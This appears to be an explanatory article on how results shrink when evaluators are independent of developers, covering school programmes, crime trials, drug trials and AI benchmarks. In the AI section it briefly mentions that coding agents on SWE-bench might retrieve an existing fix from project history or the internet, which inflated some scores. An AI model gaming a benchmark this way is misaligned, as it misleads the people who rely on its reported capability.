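# How Results Shrink When the Evaluator Is Independent of the Developer: Evidence from Education, Medicine and AI

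## What independent evaluation means and how a gap is measured

Developers of school programmes, medicines and AI models usually test their own products, and their results often look better than the ones outsiders get. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared evaluations from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of reviewed education research. Within the same programme, studies conducted or funded by the developer showed average benefits 1.7 times as large as independent studies.

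A developer is anyone who made the product or profits from it, and an independent evaluator is a tester with no stake in the result. The difference between their results matters because buyers use them to choose between products. A school choosing between two reading programmes, one evaluated only by its maker and the other by an outsider, may well pick the worse one if it takes both results at face value.

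### Effect sizes, trials and benchmarks

Calling one effect "1.7 times as large" as another requires a unit of benefit. Education researchers mostly use the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores scatter around their average. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. After a reading programme, children read 20 words a minute on average, while children who did not have the programme read 15. The comparison group's scores have an SD of 10 words a minute, so the effect size is (20 − 15) ÷ 10 = 0.5 SD.

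The subtraction measures the programme's effect only if the two groups were alike at the start. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which children or schools get the programme, so any differences between the groups beforehand are due to chance.

Evans and Yuan (2022) note in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies* that many researchers use a rule of thumb from 1969, which counts 0.2 SD as small and 0.8 SD as large. An effect of 0.5 SD is midway between the two, but few real programmes have effects that large. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, put the typical effect at 0.10 SD on broad tests of a whole subject and 0.17 SD on narrower ones.

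Effects this small are hard to distinguish from zero. Researchers therefore report a trial's result with a confidence interval, usually a 95% one. If they repeated the trial many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Sims and colleagues cite an English trial of the Embedding Formative Assessment programme, which found an effect of 0.10 SD with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21. That effect is respectable by the standards of the field, but the interval includes zero. Across trials funded by two large public funders, one English and one American, the median interval was 0.24 SD wide.

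Claims about AI models mostly rest instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks. In each, the model must fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests check the repair. The model works on such tasks through a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold moved the SWE-bench Verified score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that needs hardly any scaffold, developers' scores match independent runs.

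### The jobs an evaluator does

An evaluation involves at least five jobs, which different people may do: paying for it, choosing the outcome measure (the test or scale for scoring success), running the test, analysing the data, and deciding whether to publish the results. The developer may do all, some or none of these jobs.

Wolf and colleagues count a study as the developer's if the developer conducted or funded it. The category therefore includes both a company that ran the whole study itself and one that paid a university to run it and had no further involvement. The 1.7 figure is an average over all such arrangements, so it probably does not fit each of them equally well.

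An organisation can pay for an evaluation without controlling it. Epoch AI ran the same models through many hosting companies in an experiment. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to those companies, paid for the credits on its own platform, while Epoch AI kept full editorial control. The published article lists faults that appeared when requests went through OpenRouter, including one in which a host never received the right setting for how hard the model should reason. Similarly, the Luminos Fund, an education charity, financed a paper by Rossiter and colleagues that reanalyses data including results from a Luminos programme in Liberia. The funder had an interest in the subject, but the researchers did the analysis and posted their data and code for anyone to check.

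It is easier to overlook who wrote the outcome measure. EdCentral, an education research site, summarises a review of 373 studies that sorted outcome measures by whether they came from the programme's developer, the researchers who ran the study, or people with no connection to the study or the programme. The review split this last group into broad tests of a subject and narrow tests of particular skills. An outside team can recruit the schools, run the lottery and do the statistics honestly, and still score the programme on a test that its developer wrote.

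Wolf and colleagues point out that a government or foundation usually funds an independent researcher's study and will expect a report even if the results disappoint. A developer that commissions a study and dislikes the results can choose not to release it.

### The gap as a difference and as a ratio

Write $D$ for the effect that the developer finds and $I$ for the effect that the independent evaluator finds. The evaluator gap is then either a difference or a ratio:

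$$G = D - I \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \frac{D}{I}$$

If a developer's trial finds an effect of 0.34 SD and an outsider's trial of the same programme finds 0.20 SD, the difference is 0.14 SD and the ratio is 1.7. The ratio is easier to remember, but it can exaggerate a small difference when the independent effect is close to zero. Results of 0.10 and 0.02 SD differ by only 0.08 SD, but their ratio is 5. If the outsider finds no effect, there is no ratio to report. This problem is common in education, where Sims and colleagues estimate the average effect on broad tests at 0.04 SD, giving more weight to more precise trials.

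One pair of trials also cannot establish much. If each of the two trials above has a typical interval of 0.12 SD either side of its result, and their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(0.12² + 0.12²), or about 0.17 SD, so the gap of 0.14 could be from −0.03 to 0.31. Averaging over four such pairs would halve the margin, and the interval around the same gap would then exclude zero. Researchers therefore rely on meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, usually gives more weight to the more precise ones, and can adjust for differences in study design. The 1.7 figure comes from an analysis of this kind.

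Pooling results across programmes can produce a gap between developer and independent results even when every study is accurate. Suppose programme A raises scores by 0.30 SD and programme B by 0.10 SD, and every study measures these effects exactly. If developers have run three studies of A and one of B, their average is 0.25 SD. If independent evaluators have run one study of A and three of B, their average is 0.15 SD. The ratio is about 1.7. A same-product comparison, which sets developer and independent results for the same product against each other, correctly finds no gap for either programme. Wolf and colleagues made their comparison within programmes for this reason. Their article's abstract, reprinted in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), reports evidence that the programmes developers evaluated were not simply more effective ones.

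With AI models, it can be hard to define "the same product." When outsiders tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, its safeguards refused some tasks and passed others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused about 35% of tasks on one benchmark of long tasks. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Which set to compare with the developer's own figure depends on whether the comparison is meant to assess the model or the service that customers get.

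Both scores must also come from the same version of the same benchmark. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI systems on command-line tasks, changed the time and computing power allowed, repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy. The difference between a developer's score on version 3.0 and an outsider's score on version 4.0 is therefore not an evaluator gap.

### Why standard deviations are a slippery unit

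Both formulas assume that $D$ and $I$ are in the same unit. Effect sizes are all reported in SDs, but the size of an SD varies from study to study. Rossiter and colleagues gathered 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Among those that measured reading speed in correct words per minute, one extra word per minute equalled 0.03 SD in one study and 0.55 SD in another.

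Their comparison of two programmes, one in Kenya and one in Uganda, shows how this happens. Both gave schools materials, trained the teachers and used the same reading assessment. The Kenyan children read 45 words a minute, against 31 in the comparison schools, a gain of 14. The Ugandan children gained about 2. Yet the reported effect was larger in Uganda, at 0.64 SD for reading overall, against 0.46 SD across the reading tasks in Kenya. In the Ugandan comparison schools 96% of children could not read any words of the passage, so scores varied little, with an SD of 4 words against 29 in Kenya. Dividing the gain in words by the SD gives about 0.5 in both countries.

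The effect size also depends on the analyst's choices. The SD can come from the comparison group before the programme, the same group afterwards, or the whole sample. For one programme in Yemen, this choice alone changed the effect from about 0.4 SD to more than 1.0 SD. Rossiter and colleagues also cite a case from India in which two ways of scoring the same answers gave effects of 0.32 and 0.66 SD.

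A gap between a developer's study and an outsider's can come partly from the units used. A developer who tests a programme on a narrow band of struggling readers will report a bigger effect size than an outsider who tests it on a whole year group, even if the children gain the same number of words, because the gain is divided by a smaller standard deviation (SD). If both use the same test and divide by the same SD, the ratio of their effect sizes equals the ratio of the raw gains. Otherwise, readers need the raw gains, and only 23% of the papers that Rossiter and colleagues examined gave both raw and standardised effects.

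### Which direction flatters, and what counts as the effect in AI

The formulas above suit claims that a programme works or that a model is capable, where a higher score favours the developer. For a claim that a model is not dangerous, a lower score is more favourable. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 10% of the tasks on a test of hacking ability, and an outsider gets the same model to complete 25%. The developer's result is more flattering, but $D - I$ is −15 points. For claims of this kind, the difference must be $G = I - D$ and the ratio $I / D$, so that a positive difference, or a ratio above 1, always means that the developer's result flatters the product more.

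Getting a model to perform at its best takes work, which AI researchers call elicitation, and an outsider with a poor scaffold and little time will get a low score. That score widens the gap on a capability claim, which makes the developer seem to have exaggerated, but narrows it on a safety claim, so the developer's reassurance seems to have passed an independent check.

In a school trial, the effect is measured against children who did not get the programme. An AI model has no such comparison group, and its developer usually claims a gain over an earlier model or a rival. Anthropic, for instance, launched Claude Fable 5 with a table comparing it with other leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives scores on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software repair, of 80.3% for the new model and 69.2% for the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of 11.1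 points. If the new model's score were 3 points too high, the error would be under 4% of the score but 27% of the claimed gain.

Errors in the two scores cancel only if they are equal. A flaw that lifts both models by 3 points doesn't change the gain, but one that lifts the newer model more exaggerates the gain. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, reran a multilingual version of SWE-bench in a stricter set-up that hid each project's history and cut off internet access, because an agent might find the existing fix in either place. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point and that of the later Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell by 9.1 points, so the newer model's apparent gain over the older one shrank by more than 8 points.

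Chance alone can also produce a gain or a gap. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, using three models. Scores for the same combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. One model averaged 31.4%, with a best run of 32.4% and a worst of 28.8%. If a developer published the best run and an outside evaluator got the worst, their results would differ by 3.6 points. A reported improvement from 31% to 33% may therefore be due to chance if each score comes from a single run.

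Some gains are too large for random error to explain. Vellum, an AI software company, reports Anthropic's results on a benchmark of scientific work, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The standard error, roughly half the margin on either side of a 95% interval, was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If both errors are at the top of that range and independent, the margin on the difference is about 12 points, well below the gain of 28. The 2.3-point difference between Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same table is too small to show which is better.

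### Four possible causes of a gap

Apart from chance and differences in units, a raw gap can have four causes. First, developers may bias the result, knowingly or not, through the measure they choose, the analysis they run or the studies they never release. Second, developers may deliver the product better than anyone else does. The larger effect is then real, but ordinary buyers will not get it. Education researchers disagree about how often this happens. Third, the independent evaluator may have tested a different version of the product, or tested it on different people or under different conditions. Comparing results for the same product only partly rules this out. Fourth, independent evaluators may have biases of their own, because a rival funds them, they want to debunk the product, or they put too little effort into making an unfamiliar product work.

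## How large the gap is in education, crime prevention and medicine

Researchers in education, criminology and medicine have often compared developers' results with those of independent evaluators, and nearly all of their estimates show that developers report better results. These estimates are hard to put on one scale because each field has measured different things. Most of the comparisons also can't show whether the developers' results were better because of bias or because the product was better.

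### School programmes

The 1.7 figure for school programmes comes from a project that Rebecca Wolf's team at Johns Hopkins University first presented as a draft in March 2019. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, the team took about 170 reading and mathematics studies, dating back to 1984, from the What Works Clearinghouse. Developers or distributors had conducted or funded 73 of them, and independent researchers ran the other 96.

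Across all the studies in the draft, developers reported average benefits 70% larger than independent researchers did. For the 18 programmes with both developer and independent studies, the developers' gains tended to be 80% higher.

The 1.7 comes from the final version, published a year later as Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*. Wolf and colleagues calculated it within programmes, after adjusting for features of the study and the programme, so it corresponds to the draft's 80%. The draft's 70% is numerically equivalent to the 1.7, but it came from a looser comparison across everything.

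In the draft figures, the gap across all studies was slightly smaller than the gap within programmes. If developers had mostly evaluated the better programmes, it would have been larger, because it would also include the difference in quality. The 18 programmes may be unusual, though, since outsiders are more likely to test a programme that is already popular.

The gap is modest in SDs. If an independent study finds an effect of 0.10 SD, which is typical for a broad test, a developer's study of the same programme would show about 0.17 SD, or 0.07 more. Eighteen programmes are just enough to detect a gap that small, if the gap is the same for every programme and the studies are as precise as large publicly funded trials. Across 141 large publicly commissioned trials, the 95% interval was on average 0.30 SD wide, or 0.15 SD either side of the result. The margin on the difference between two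 such trials is 0.15 × √2, or 0.21 SD, and averaging over 18 pairs reduces it to 0.21 ÷ √18, or 0.05 SD. Many school studies are smaller than these trials, so the direction of the gap is more certain than the exact ratio.

Wolf also allowed for other differences between studies that affect the size of the reported gain. Children usually gain more from a personal tutor than from a new curriculum taught to the whole class, younger children gain more than older ones, and reported effects are larger in small studies than in big ones. Within these categories, the developers' results were still larger.

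Smaller education studies tend to report larger effects. In Cheung and Slavin's analysis of 645 studies, effects were roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones. They were also roughly twice as large on tests that the experimenters had made themselves. Neitzel and colleagues found that effects in the Clearinghouse's own reading and mathematics studies shrank as samples grew, even with controls for research design, type of programme and type of outcome. Both sets of findings come from abstracts on the Best Evidence Encyclopedia site.

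It may not be fair to adjust for all of this. If a developer runs small trials because they are more likely to produce an impressive number, adjusting for trial size removes part of the gap that the comparison is supposed to measure. The adjusted 1.7 applies to two studies that are alike in the features adjusted for. A head teacher reading a developer's brochure sees the unadjusted result, which may overstate the product's effect by more than that or by less.

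Undisclosed developer funding probably makes the estimated gap too small. Researchers did not always report that a developer had paid for their study, and Wolf often had to contact them to find out. Any developer-funded study that was still counted as independent would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Excluding pupils from the analysis can affect a study's results as much as who runs the study. At the 2019 conference, the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a study that dropped struggling pupils from the treatment group when they failed to finish the programme, but kept weak readers and their low scores in the comparison group. Wolf found similar differences when she compared developer and independent studies, including a developer's study that removed some pupils after the lottery had assigned them to the programme.

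If scores follow a bell curve and the weakest 5% of treated pupils leave the analysis, the average of those who remain rises by about 0.11 SD, even if the programme has no effect. That is as large as the typical effect of a programme on a broad test. The distortion would usually be smaller in practice, because the pupils who drop out are not exactly the weakest 5%.

All of these studies had passed the Clearinghouse's quality review, so obviously poor research by developers can't fully explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, another group had found a developer effect in 2016 in a smaller set of the Clearinghouse's mathematics studies. Wolf asked researchers who heard her present the draft whether the result surprised them, and all of them said no.

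### Crime prevention

Criminologists have sorted trials by how much influence the evaluator had over the treatment, rather than by who paid. A very influential evaluator might have designed the programme, trained its staff or supervised its delivery. The outcome measured is usually recidivism, meaning whether participants offend again.

In 300 randomised field trials of programmes aimed at individuals, trials with very influential evaluators reported consistently and substantially larger effects than the other trials. Of 50 earlier meta-analyses on crime and its treatment, 12 had checked whether the evaluator's involvement made a difference, and 11 of those found larger effects when the evaluator was involved. The 12 meta-analyses probably drew on some of the same trials, so their findings are not independent of each other.

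Random assignment makes each trial's own estimate credible, but whether a programme's inventor evaluated it was not random. Inventors may work on different kinds of programme, with different offenders, and at an earlier stage, when the programme is small and the staff are keen. The comparison was not between trials of the same programme, and pooling 300 trials does not remove these differences.

Influence is also a difficult yardstick to use because an evaluator who supervises the staff has more opportunity both to bias the result and to make the programme work. Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argues that systematic bias from conflicts of interest may account for the difference. If so, Eisner points out, nobody can estimate a programme's true effect from its developer's trials without knowing roughly how large the bias is. The crime literature therefore gives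 good evidence that a gap exists, but much weaker evidence about how much of it an ordinary probation service should subtract from a developer's results.

### Counting favourable drug studies

Medicine has by far the most data. Cochrane, an international network that synthesises medical evidence, published the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review, whose search ended in 2015, gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies funded in other ways. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts more than 8,000 trials across those papers.

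Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to have favourable efficacy results (risk ratio 1.27, 95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. For favourable conclusions, which are what the researchers wrote about their results, the ratio was 1.34 (interval 1.19 to 1.51).

The efficacy figure has been stable. The review's earlier version included 48 papers. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, gives that version's efficacy ratio as 1.24, based on 14 papers covering 1,588 studies.

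The risk ratio of 1.27 means that industry trials reached favourable results 1.27 times as often, not that they found effects 27% larger. Suppose a result counts as favourable when it is statistically significant, and independent trials of a drug reach significance half the time. A company could reach significance 1.27 times as often by reporting an effect about 18% larger from trials of the same size. It could also do so by running trials with 38% more patients and reporting the effect accurately, because a larger trial detects the same effect more often. In that case the risk ratio would still be 1.27, but the evaluator gap would be zero.

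In some animal experiments, the group of studies with more favourable conclusions found smaller effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* is a meta-analysis of animal studies that tested the effect of statins, which lower cholesterol, on clogged arteries. Among studies with some industry money, 18 of 19 drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 among the rest. The ratio is 1.26, close to Cochrane's figures, although its interval runs from 0.99 to 1.60. Yet the studies without industry money found larger effects. A plausible reason is that companies use animal results to decide which drugs to take into expensive human trials, so they lose money if those results are too optimistic.

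Nineteen of the 75 papers in the Cochrane review reported on effect sizes, but they gave their data in such different forms, and their findings varied so much, that the reviewers could not pool them. This review, the largest in medicine, therefore has no figure to compare with the 1.7 from education.

The review's evidence on harms is even more limited, with four papers giving a ratio of 1.37 (interval 0.64 to 2.93). The reviewers describe the harms results as similar in the two groups, but the interval is wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction. They rate the quality of the evidence as very low for harms, moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

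The review also checked how well the researchers had run their trials, using medicine's standard list of things that can bias a trial. Cochrane found no difference between industry and other studies on four of these: whether the sequence that assigns patients was truly random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether many patients were lost before the end, and whether the researchers left out outcomes they had measured. Industry studies did better, with a ratio of 1.25, on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment.

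So a reader who used the standard checklist to decide which trials to trust would, if anything, prefer the industry trials, even though those are more likely to favour the sponsor. The stated conclusions also matched the results less often in the industry studies, with a ratio of 0.83 from six papers.

The reviewers infer that industry sponsorship brings biases that the checklist does not detect. That may be right, but their comparison cannot establish it alone. The checklist covers how researchers ran a trial, but not whether the sponsor chose a drug that was likely to succeed or compared it with a weak treatment. The studies in the two groups were often about different drugs, so the ratio could also be above 1 because companies tested only their most promising products.

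### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by using the many cases in which different funders paid for trials of the same two drugs. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, and over the next decade and a half it paid for trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials were randomised and double-blind, and they measured the same standard outcomes.

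Oostrom then did this systematically, using data mainly from two meta-analyses that had searched for every double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics, published or not. The main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). Oostrom classifies sponsorship by arm rather than by trial. A drug's arm counts as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer paid for the trial, employed an author or appeared in an author's declared conflicts of interest. A rival drug's arm in the same trial counts as unsponsored unless its own manufacturer or marketer was also involved.

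Paroxetine, an antidepressant, shows how the comparison works. The outcome is the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half. In trials where paroxetine was sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% of those on a placebo did, a benefit of 16 percentage points. Without sponsorship the figures were 25% and 23%, a benefit of 2 points. The evaluator gap is 16 − 2 = 14 points. (The ratio is 8, because the independent effect is so close to zero.)

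Patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, 31% against 23%. Comparing only the patients on paroxetine would therefore have overstated the difference, at 22 points. Across Oostrom's data, sponsored trials report better results in their least effective arm too.

Drugs differ in how many trials they have, so Oostrom combined them in a regression:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + X_{ij}\gamma + G_{d(i),p(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

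Here $y_{ij}$ is how well arm $i$ of trial $j$ did relative to the placebo or, if there was none, to the least effective arm. $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. $X_{ij}$ contains the rating scale and the decade of publication, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. $G$ gives each drug in each pairing its own baseline, so the regression compares paroxetine-against-placebo trials only with other trials that include the same pair. $\beta$ is the average gap that remains between arms with and without the maker's involvement.

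The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.17 SD, with a standard error of 0.052 and a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. The average relative efficacy of an arm is 0.35 SD, so Oostrom describes a sponsored drug as 49% more effective. Sponsorship also adds 10 percentage points to a drug's chance of being significantly better than the others in its trial, from a base of 24%, and 28 points to its chance of being the best in the trial, from a base of 39%.

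The 0.17 and the 49% are not directly comparable with the education figures. Oostrom standardises results across trial arms, so the SD here measures how much whole groups of patients differ from one another, which is usually much less than individual pupils do. The 49% also has a different base, because it divides the gap by an average over all arms rather than by the independent effect. That average includes sponsored arms and arms that score zero because they are the point of comparison.

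Timing could explain part of the gap, because companies tend to test their drugs early, and a drug that did well by chance in its first trials will look worse in later ones, whoever pays for them. Allowing for the time since the drug's approval lowers the gap to 0.14 SD, and restricting the data to trials published after approval gives about the same result. Adjusting for dose, trial length, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and dropouts leaves it at 0.16 SD. Giving large trials more weight reduces the gap most, to 0.10 SD, so small trials seem to contribute more than their share of it, as they do in education.

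The estimated gap also varies by treatment. It is 0.22 SD for antidepressants and 0.09 SD for antipsychotics, though the antipsychotic estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the antidepressant estimate.

The most important question for the evaluator gap is who the other tester is. A trial of Effexor funded by Eli Lilly is not funded by Wyeth, which makes the drug, but Eli Lilly is not neutral either. Oostrom finds a gap of 0.16 SD when the comparison includes trials with no sponsored arm, mostly by governments and universities, and 0.25 SD when every trial has industry funding.

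That is roughly what one would expect if every company tilts results towards its own drug, because the gap between two rivals' results then includes two biases instead of one. But the standard errors are 0.06 and 0.11, so the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. The 0.16 is still the better measure of what happens when the tester has no stake in the result.

The herbal remedy St John's wort is an example of a treatment tested with a rival's backing. A 1996 meta-analysis without industry sponsorship found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not claim it worked for such patients. Both findings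 could be correct, because the choice of patients strongly influenced the result.

Holding the drugs fixed also lets Oostrom test the alternative explanation for Cochrane's result, that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and compare them with weaker competitors. Companies do both, and both practices inflate any comparison that mixes different drugs. But a sizeable gap remains after the regression removes these effects, and Oostrom attributes most of it to unpublished trials.

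Sponsors were not randomly assigned to trials, and a sponsor might recruit patients who are more willing to take their pills, or monitor them more closely, without the published report recording it. The estimate also relies heavily on older drugs, because drugs whose patents have expired are the most likely to have trials with different sponsors. The average trial dates from 2001, and the gap is smaller in trials published after 2005, when many medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients.

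Psychiatry may not be typical of medicine either. Clinicians score depression by observing the patient, which leaves more room for judgement than a blood test does. But it is hard to predict who will respond to a psychiatric drug, so a sponsor may find it harder to arrange a favourable trial.

A gap of this size could affect which drugs reach the market. US regulators had approved 23 of the 30 drugs in Oostrom's data. If approval depends on pre-approval trial results in the way the data suggest, two of the 23 would lose approval if each drug's results were 0.17 SD lower. A similar calculation implies that doctors would write 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions. Both estimates are rough because they assume that regulators and doctors do not already discount a sponsor's trials.

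Oostrom's estimates all concern the effect of company funding. Researchers can also favour a treatment out of loyalty because they invented it or trained in it, a bias psychotherapy researchers call allegiance. An academic with a strong allegiance but no company funding counts as unsponsored in data like these, so some of the apparently independent results may also be biased towards either drug.

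### The estimates side by side

The gaps in the table are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared across rows. The last column matters more because it lists the explanations that each comparison rules out.

| Field | Comparison | Gap | What the design can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 73 developer and 96 independent studies in the 2019 draft | Developers' effects 70% larger | Research too poor to pass the Clearinghouse's review |
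| Education | Same programme, with adjustments, by Wolf and colleagues | Developers' effects 1.7 times as large | Developers simply having better programmes |
| Crime prevention | 300 randomised trials, by the evaluator's influence over treatment | Substantially larger effects with very influential evaluators | Unequal groups within a trial, but not differences between programmes |
| Medicine | Industry and other studies in the papers pooled by Cochrane | Favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as common; no pooled effect size | Faults on the standard checklist as the main cause, but not differences between drugs |
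| Psychiatric drugs | Same drug pairs under different sponsors, by Oostrom | 0.17 SD across trial arms; 0.16 SD where some trials had no sponsored arm | Better drugs, weaker rivals, and recorded differences in dose and patients as the main cause |

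## When the developer writes or grades the test

Cheung and Slavin's analysis showed that education studies tend to find larger effects on tests that the experimenters made themselves. Slavin and Madden (2009), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, explain how this can happen without any dishonesty. They imagine a researcher who thinks biology pupils should repeat famous historical experiments, such as Pasteur's refutation of spontaneous generation. Some classes do this while others carry on with ordinary laboratory work. On a test about the historical experiments, the first group will do better because the other classes never studied them. On a general science test, the two groups may score the same, even though the first group did learn something.

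### Testing what only one group studied

Slavin and Madden call a test treatment-inherent if it covers content that only the programme's pupils studied, and treatment-independent if both groups studied it. A good result on a treatment-inherent test shows that pupils learned something from their lessons, but not that other lessons would have taught the material less well or that the material is worth teaching. In another of their imaginary trials, pupils who study Latin score 2.0 SD higher than the rest in Latin but no higher in English vocabulary. Someone reviewing vocabulary teaching who averaged the two results would credit Latin with a gain of 1.0 SD instead of zero.

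How much a test inflates the effect depends on how many of its questions cover the programme's own content. Suppose a programme raises a child's chance of a correct answer by $g$ on questions about material it taught, and by nothing on all others. If a test has $k$ such questions and its scores have an SD of $s$, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{kg}{s}$$

Let $g$ be 30 percentage points and $s$ be 6 questions. An independent test with 2 questions on the programme's material gives an effect of 2 × 0.3 ÷ 6, or 0.10 SD. The developer's own test, with 10 such questions, gives 0.50 SD. Both figures are accurate, even though the children and the amount they learned are the same.

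Real studies show differences of about this size. Slavin and Madden examined the studies accepted by the What Works Clearinghouse by February 2008 that had at least one treatment-inherent test. In seven mathematics studies, the average effect was +0.45 SD on the treatment-inherent tests and −0.03 SD on the treatment-independent ones. In ten reading studies, the averages were +0.51 and +0.06. The averages hardly change when only studies that used both kinds of test are included. In three of the five mathematics studies that used both, the two kinds gave effects in opposite directions.

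These are simple averages of a few studies. Slavin and Madden also sorted the tests themselves, using the rules of the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a review service. Slavin wrote reviews for the service, and the article defends its policy.

Those rules depend on both who wrote the test and what each group studied. A standardised algebra test is treatment-inherent if only the programme's pupils have had algebra lessons. A test that the developer wrote is acceptable if both groups studied the same content and only the teaching method differed. The same test can therefore be fair in one trial and unfair in another. *Targeted school‐based interventions for improving reading and mathematics for students*, a review of help for struggling older pupils, accepts only standardised tests and gives Star Math as an example. Slavin and Madden object to the STAR tests in studies of Accelerated Reader and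 Accelerated Math because those programmes use STAR to check pupils' progress. Both positions are reasonable, since the objection doesn't apply to a programme that never uses STAR.

The clearest case is Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. One study compared its users with two other groups. Children in the first group used mathematics and drawing software and had no lessons on word sounds, while children in the second learned the same content from a teacher. On the same set of tests, Daisy Quest's users scored 0.85 SD higher than the untaught children and 0.46 SD lower than those taught by a teacher. The second result matters to a school that already teaches word sounds.

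The Clearinghouse gave Daisy Quest its highest rating, mostly because of comparisons with untaught children. It gave Saxon Math the same rating, letting an effect of +0.65 SD on a test matched to the programme outweigh several studies that had found almost no effect on conventional tests. Slavin and Madden feared that developers would learn to commission studies with such tests. In 2006 the Clearinghouse's leaders had defended counting them, arguing that tests match programmes to varying degrees and that nobody can draw a clear line between a fair match and an excessive one. The line is hard to draw for some tests, but hardly for the ones described above. The Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2023) now has reviewers assess whether outcome measures in literacy and mathematics are independent.

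### Researcher-made and independent tests

Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) wrote the review of 373 studies that EdCentral summarises, which covers 1,553 effect sizes in reading, behaviour, science and mathematics. The typical effects mentioned earlier, 0.10 SD on broad tests and 0.17 SD on narrow ones, come from the review's independent tests. Effects were much larger on tests made by the programme's developer or the study's own researchers. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, report Wolf and Harbatkin's estimate of the difference as 0.24 to 0.32 SD within the same study.

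A difference within one study is strong evidence because the pupils, the teaching and the random assignment are the same for both tests. Wolf and Harbatkin also found that the two kinds of test seem to overlap only slightly in what they measure, so a developer's reading test and an independent reading test may assess largely different abilities.

The difference is also big enough to affect the gap between developers' results and those of independent evaluators. The ratio of 1.7 that Wolf and colleagues found for developer-commissioned studies amounts to a gap of about 0.07 SD on a typical broad test. If a self-made test adds 0.28 SD, a gap of that size could arise if developers used such tests in just 25 percentage points more of their studies than independent evaluators did. But Wolf and colleagues adjusted for features of each study, so test choice may account for little of the ratio they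 found.

To find the cause, Gilbert and Soland analysed every pupil's answer to every question for 54 outcomes in 32 randomised trials. Most meta-analyses use each group's average total score. They classed 35 of the outcomes as measured by researcher-made tests, which were written for the study, and 19 as measured by independent tests, which already existed. If they couldn't identify a test, they counted it as researcher-made. The average effect was 0.10 SD on the independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on the researcher-made ones, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.22 for the difference.

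A programme that improves a general skill, such as reading comprehension, should help pupils about equally on every question that needs the skill, while one that teaches particular words or facts will help a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others. Gilbert and Soland therefore measured how unevenly each programme's effect was spread, using the standard deviation of its effects on individual questions. This averaged 0.20 on researcher-made tests and 0.10 on independent ones.

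On one 24-word vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word *settle* was more than 3 SD. In a simple average, that one word would account for a quarter of the total, although the programme had reportedly not taught it directly. Other researchers had examined 15 trials in the same way, and in one of them, removing a single question cut the effect by 40%.

Tests whose effects varied more from question to question also tended to have larger average effects. Once Gilbert and Soland allow for this, the gap between researcher-made and independent tests falls from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, or by about 15%. They suggest that researchers try to write questions that match the programme but can't predict which ones will match best, so the average effect is high and the effects on individual questions vary widely.

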